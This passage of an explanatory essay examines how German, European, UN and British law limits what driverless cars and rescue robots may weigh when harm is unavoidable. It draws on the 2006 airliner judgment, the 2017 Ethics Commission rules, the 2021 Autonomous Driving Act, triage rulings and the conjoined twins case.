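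The statistical version and the cost function of Geisslinger and colleagues both leave out one feature of the original problem, how the harm comes about. In the driverless version of the footbridge case, a car can save five pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The function depends on the risks to those six people and how equally they are spread, but it has no term for using the passenger as a means. Someone who thinks the push from the footbridge is wrong has a reason to add such a term, but would be unlikely to notice its absence by studying only average risks.

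## What the law allows a machine to weigh

The law may limit what a carmaker's software can consider when a car can't save everyone. Germany has some of the most detailed rules. In 2006, its Constitutional Court ruled on sacrificing a few people to save many. A government commission drew up rules for driverless cars in 2017, and parliament turned some of them into law in 2021.

### The hijacked airliner

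In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands were met. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. The act let the defence minister order the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use to kill people.

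The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* for two reasons. The constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief, and shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and human dignity. The state would be treating them as mere objects by killing them "as a means to save others".

Suppose a hijacked airliner with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium, where the crash would also kill 1,000 spectators. If the air force shoots the plane down over open country, 100 people die instead of 1,100. The argument from numbers is even stronger here than in the switch case, because the passengers will die within minutes anyway. The court rejected it, holding that the constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last, and that officials could rarely be certain the passengers were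 doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptor crews can find out very little about what is happening on board.

The government's duty to protect people on the ground did not change the result, because the court held that the state has wide discretion in how it protects lives but may use only constitutional means. It called the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up.

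The court used the word "means" more broadly than philosophers do in the doctrine of double effect. If the passengers had escaped before the missile hit, shooting down the plane would still have saved the spectators, so under the doctrine the passengers' deaths would be a side effect. A programmer who checked only whether a victim's death was causally necessary to save the others would therefore miss what the court objected to.

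The judgment restricts killing, but it doesn't stop a rescuer from going to the larger group. A fire service's robot that goes to the three people in Room B doesn't kill the woman in Room A or the children in Room C. The judgment is more relevant to a car that swerves into someone who would otherwise have been safe.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired it, and the other 13 members included lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, appeared in June 2017 and contains 20 rules.

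Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission saw that following this rule could still cause harm, because hitting a road tanker might spill oil, and damaging a city's power grid might hurt people elsewhere. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

Under Rule 8, programmers can't settle a real choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission noted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. German criminal lawyers had discussed such cases long before Foot. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) cites a 1915 example by Josef Kohler, in which a driver who can't stop has people ahead of him and on both sides. In a 1951 example by Hans Welzel,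 a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Neither Kohler nor Welzel thought the man should be punished. But Kirchmair points out that they were asking whether to punish somebody after an emergency, whereas a programmer decides in advance what should happen. A court can excuse a driver's split-second decision without endorsing it as a rule for programming cars.

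Rule 9 bans any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also bans "offsetting" victims against one another, which means justifying some deaths by the lives they save. However, it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The rule also forbids people involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved.

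The second and third parts of the rule are hard to reconcile. A car programmed to injure as few people as possible will sometimes hit one person to spare five, which looks like offsetting. The commission argued that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in the interest of all of them beforehand, including the people the cars later kill. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify in advance.

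The condition that everyone must benefit equally is hard to meet. Suppose the programming cuts the yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 4 for people who usually walk in groups, but only to 9 for those who usually walk alone. Everyone is safer, but not equally, so the condition is not met. If the risk to solitary walkers rose to 11, they would have no selfish reason to accept the programming. They would be like Taurek's islanders in the south, who know that a policy of saving the larger group will usually work against them.

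A member of the commission told Just Auto that the airliner is different because it contains real, identifiable people, while the programmer of a car doesn't know who the victims will be. This distinction seems weaker than it sounds, because Parliament didn't know who would be on a hijacked plane either when it passed the 2005 act. The people who challenged the act were frequent flyers, and the court heard their case because they might one day be on such a plane.

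Kirchmair offers a better distinction. Shooting down an airliner is almost certain to kill everyone in it, whereas a car's options usually carry different probabilities of injury. He adds that all road users face similar risks and could agree on a common rule beforehand, unlike airline passengers and people in a stadium. The point about probability seems stronger, since many people both fly and go to stadiums. But probability doesn't always separate the two cases, because a car that swerves into a pedestrian at 80 km/h is very likely to kill her.

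The commission did not reach a consensus. It defended general programming but refused to infer from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that the answer might be different if several lives were already in immediate danger, when it seemed reasonable to lose as few as possible. It recommended further study.

### What the 2021 act requires

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. Under Kirchmair's translation of section 1e, a car that drives itself must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

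1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority.
3. If danger to human lives is unavoidable either way, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

A decree of June 2022 added what became known as the Mercedes rule, after Christoph von Hugo's remark about saving the person in the car. Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not give those people less protection than the occupants.

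Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting and its rule about people who are not involved, and it imposed no duty to save the larger group. Most German legal scholars read the constitutional guarantee of dignity as forbidding offsetting, and they would probably interpret the act in that light. One could also argue that the duty to reduce harm already requires the car to count lives, because five deaths are more harm than one. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's work on unavoidable harm, thinks that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that we are still obliged to keep the number of deaths as low as possible.

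Kirchmair criticises the act for leaving such decisions to manufacturers. He argues that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, obliges governments to make these decisions themselves. More people die if the law forbids cars to save the larger group, but if the law requires it, the state shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group. A random choice also leads to more deaths on average than saving the larger group. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids a rule to save the larger group, so each country could choose whether to adopt one.

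Kirchmair's main precedent is *Finogenov v. Russia*, a 2011 decision about the siege of a Moscow theatre. Russian forces had pumped in a gas that incapacitated the hostage-takers but also killed many hostages. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. The court did find a violation in the poor planning of the rescue. Kirchmair admits that the case differs greatly from that of a car that endangers one person to save others, because the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered.

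### The three rules under German law

These provisions treat the number, proximity and value rules very differently.

| What the car would consider | Position in German law | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not directly addressed | The act requires only that cars reduce harm |
| Physical distance, or staying on course | Not directly addressed | None |
| Relationship: occupants before others | Forbidden | 2022 decree |
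| Age, gender or disability | Forbidden | 2021 act |
| Years left to live, judged from age or health | Forbidden | 2021 act |
| Usefulness to society | Probably forbidden | 2021 act |
| Responsibility for the danger | Not directly addressed | Parliament left out the commission's rule |

The act applies to cars, but under similar rules the rescue robot could not choose Room C on the grounds that the people there are children, though many people would want it to. It could choose Room A because that is nearest, or toss a coin. It could probably choose Room B on the grounds that more people are there, because it would be saving them without killing anybody.

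The ban on personal characteristics also affects how a car may estimate deaths. A car that minimised expected deaths as accurately as possible would steer towards younger people more often, because they are more likely to survive. The act seems to rule this out, even though the programmer is trying to reduce deaths, not to favour the old. The programmer can still use impact speed and whether somebody is on foot.

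The number rule can also conflict with the protection of people outside the car. Suppose a car with four occupants will fall off a bridge unless it swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. A number rule favours swerving because four people would otherwise die, and would do so even if the four were strangers, so it does not obviously break the Mercedes rule. The commission would still object because the car would be sacrificing someone who is not involved in the risk.

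### Triage and the ban on personal features

German doctors have faced a similar ban. The Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* held that the state must protect disabled people from discrimination when there are too few intensive care beds. Disabled people had brought the case during the COVID-19 pandemic, fearing that doctors would give them the lowest priority.

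Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. In a shortage caused at least partly by an infectious disease, doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). They could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

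A banned feature such as age or disability could still influence a choice by changing a patient's chance of survival. Suppose two patients need the last bed, and one has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the illness while the other has 60 per cent because she is frail. The doctors could not choose the first patient for being less frail, but they could choose him for his better chance. The ban made a clearer difference when the chances were equal. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would then tie, because the law did not let doctors count the many extra years the younger patient could expect to live.

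Section 5c also banned taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. Suppose a patient with a 10 per cent chance of survival needs a bed for three weeks, and in that time the bed could serve three others in turn, each with a 70 per cent chance. Assume that all four will die without it. Leaving the first patient in place saves 0.1 lives on average, while moving him out saves 2.1. Doctors had to leave him there, so the law protected whoever arrived first, even when this meant more deaths. The ban makes sense because patients could hardly trust a hospital that might remove their ventilator whenever someone with better prospects arrived.

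Fourteen doctors and the doctors' union Marburger Bund supported a challenge to the law, according to the German disability council, Deutscher Behindertenrat. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void. It held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their occupation and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The federal government may legislate to fight infectious diseases, but the court thought this law dealt with a pandemic's consequences. Two of the eight judges dissented.

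The court therefore did not decide whether a ban on weighing personal features is constitutional. The Library of Congress notes that the duty to protect disabled people still stands. Germany's 16 states can pass their own triage laws. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules, since otherwise a patient's protection could depend on which state she fell ill in.

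The driving act is less vulnerable to the same objection because the constitution expressly lets the federal parliament legislate on road traffic. However, the constitution supports some parts of the act's ban more strongly than others, because its article on equal treatment mentions disability and sex but not age. A future parliament might therefore have more room to let cars spare children than to let them prefer people without disabilities.

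### The conjoined twins

In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to kill one newborn twin to save the other. The twins, Jodie and Mary, were joined at the lower abdomen. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and Jodie's heart was pumping blood for both. Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within months. If surgeons separated them, Jodie would probably live and Mary would die within minutes. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused the operation.

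The three judges held that the operation would be lawful, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward compared it to self-defence, because Mary's body was killing Jodie. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, a defence for someone who causes harm to prevent a worse one. Lord Justice Walker agreed about necessity and also thought that the surgeons' purpose would not be to kill Mary. Surgeons operated that November, and Jodie survived but Mary died.

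The judges had to address *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 case in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder and asked who could judge which life should be sacrificed. Brooke thought the twins' case did not raise this problem, because nature had already settled which of them could not live. He also discussed the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. A man frozen by cold or fear had blocked a rope ladder while dozens of people were in the water below. Others eventually pushed him off, and he was never seen again. They had not chosen him over anyone else, because he was the one blocking the ladder.

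Ward limited the decision to cases that meet three conditions. It must be impossible to save one person without causing the other's death. The other's continued existence must be certain to kill the first within a short time. The first must be capable of living independently, and the other must be incapable of it, whatever treatment she receives.

The switch case fails the second and third conditions, because the worker on the side track threatens nobody and could live for decades. A crash in which a car could hit one pedestrian instead of five fails them for the same reasons. The airliner comes closer, since the passengers will soon die anyway, but the threat to the people on the ground comes from the hijackers and the plane, not the passengers. The English judges gave weight to one death being better than two, but only after deciding that nobody needed to choose a victim. The third condition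 also depends on Mary's physical state, the kind of personal feature that German law forbids a car to consider.

### European, UN and British rules

The European Union adopted technical rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Kirchmair shows how closely they follow Germany's. A vehicle must not weigh people by personal characteristics when danger to life is unavoidable, and must not put the lives of its occupants before those of people outside. Under the regulation, the vehicle should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. This presumably means giving more room to cyclists and pedestrians, but a programmer might wonder whether a frail pedestrian may count as more vulnerable than a fit one.

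The EU rules require the vehicle to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, but do not specify whether it may hit one person to spare five. Minimising risks could mean minimising the total risk or keeping each person's risk low. In the example of the three pedestrians and the cyclist, the vehicle would take a different path depending on which of these aims it followed.

The main UN regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. An amendment in force since January 2023 lets them travel at up to 130 km/h and change lanes. The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent but has no rule for choosing between victims.

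Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The government began collecting evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The act itself does not mention trade-offs between lives.

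The British standard works well for many ordinary failures. A careful driver would have slowed down for Elaine Herzberg, so a car that did not would fail the standard. The standard is less useful when a collision is unavoidable, because careful and competent drivers may brake, swerve or freeze, and they rarely have time to count the people in front of them.
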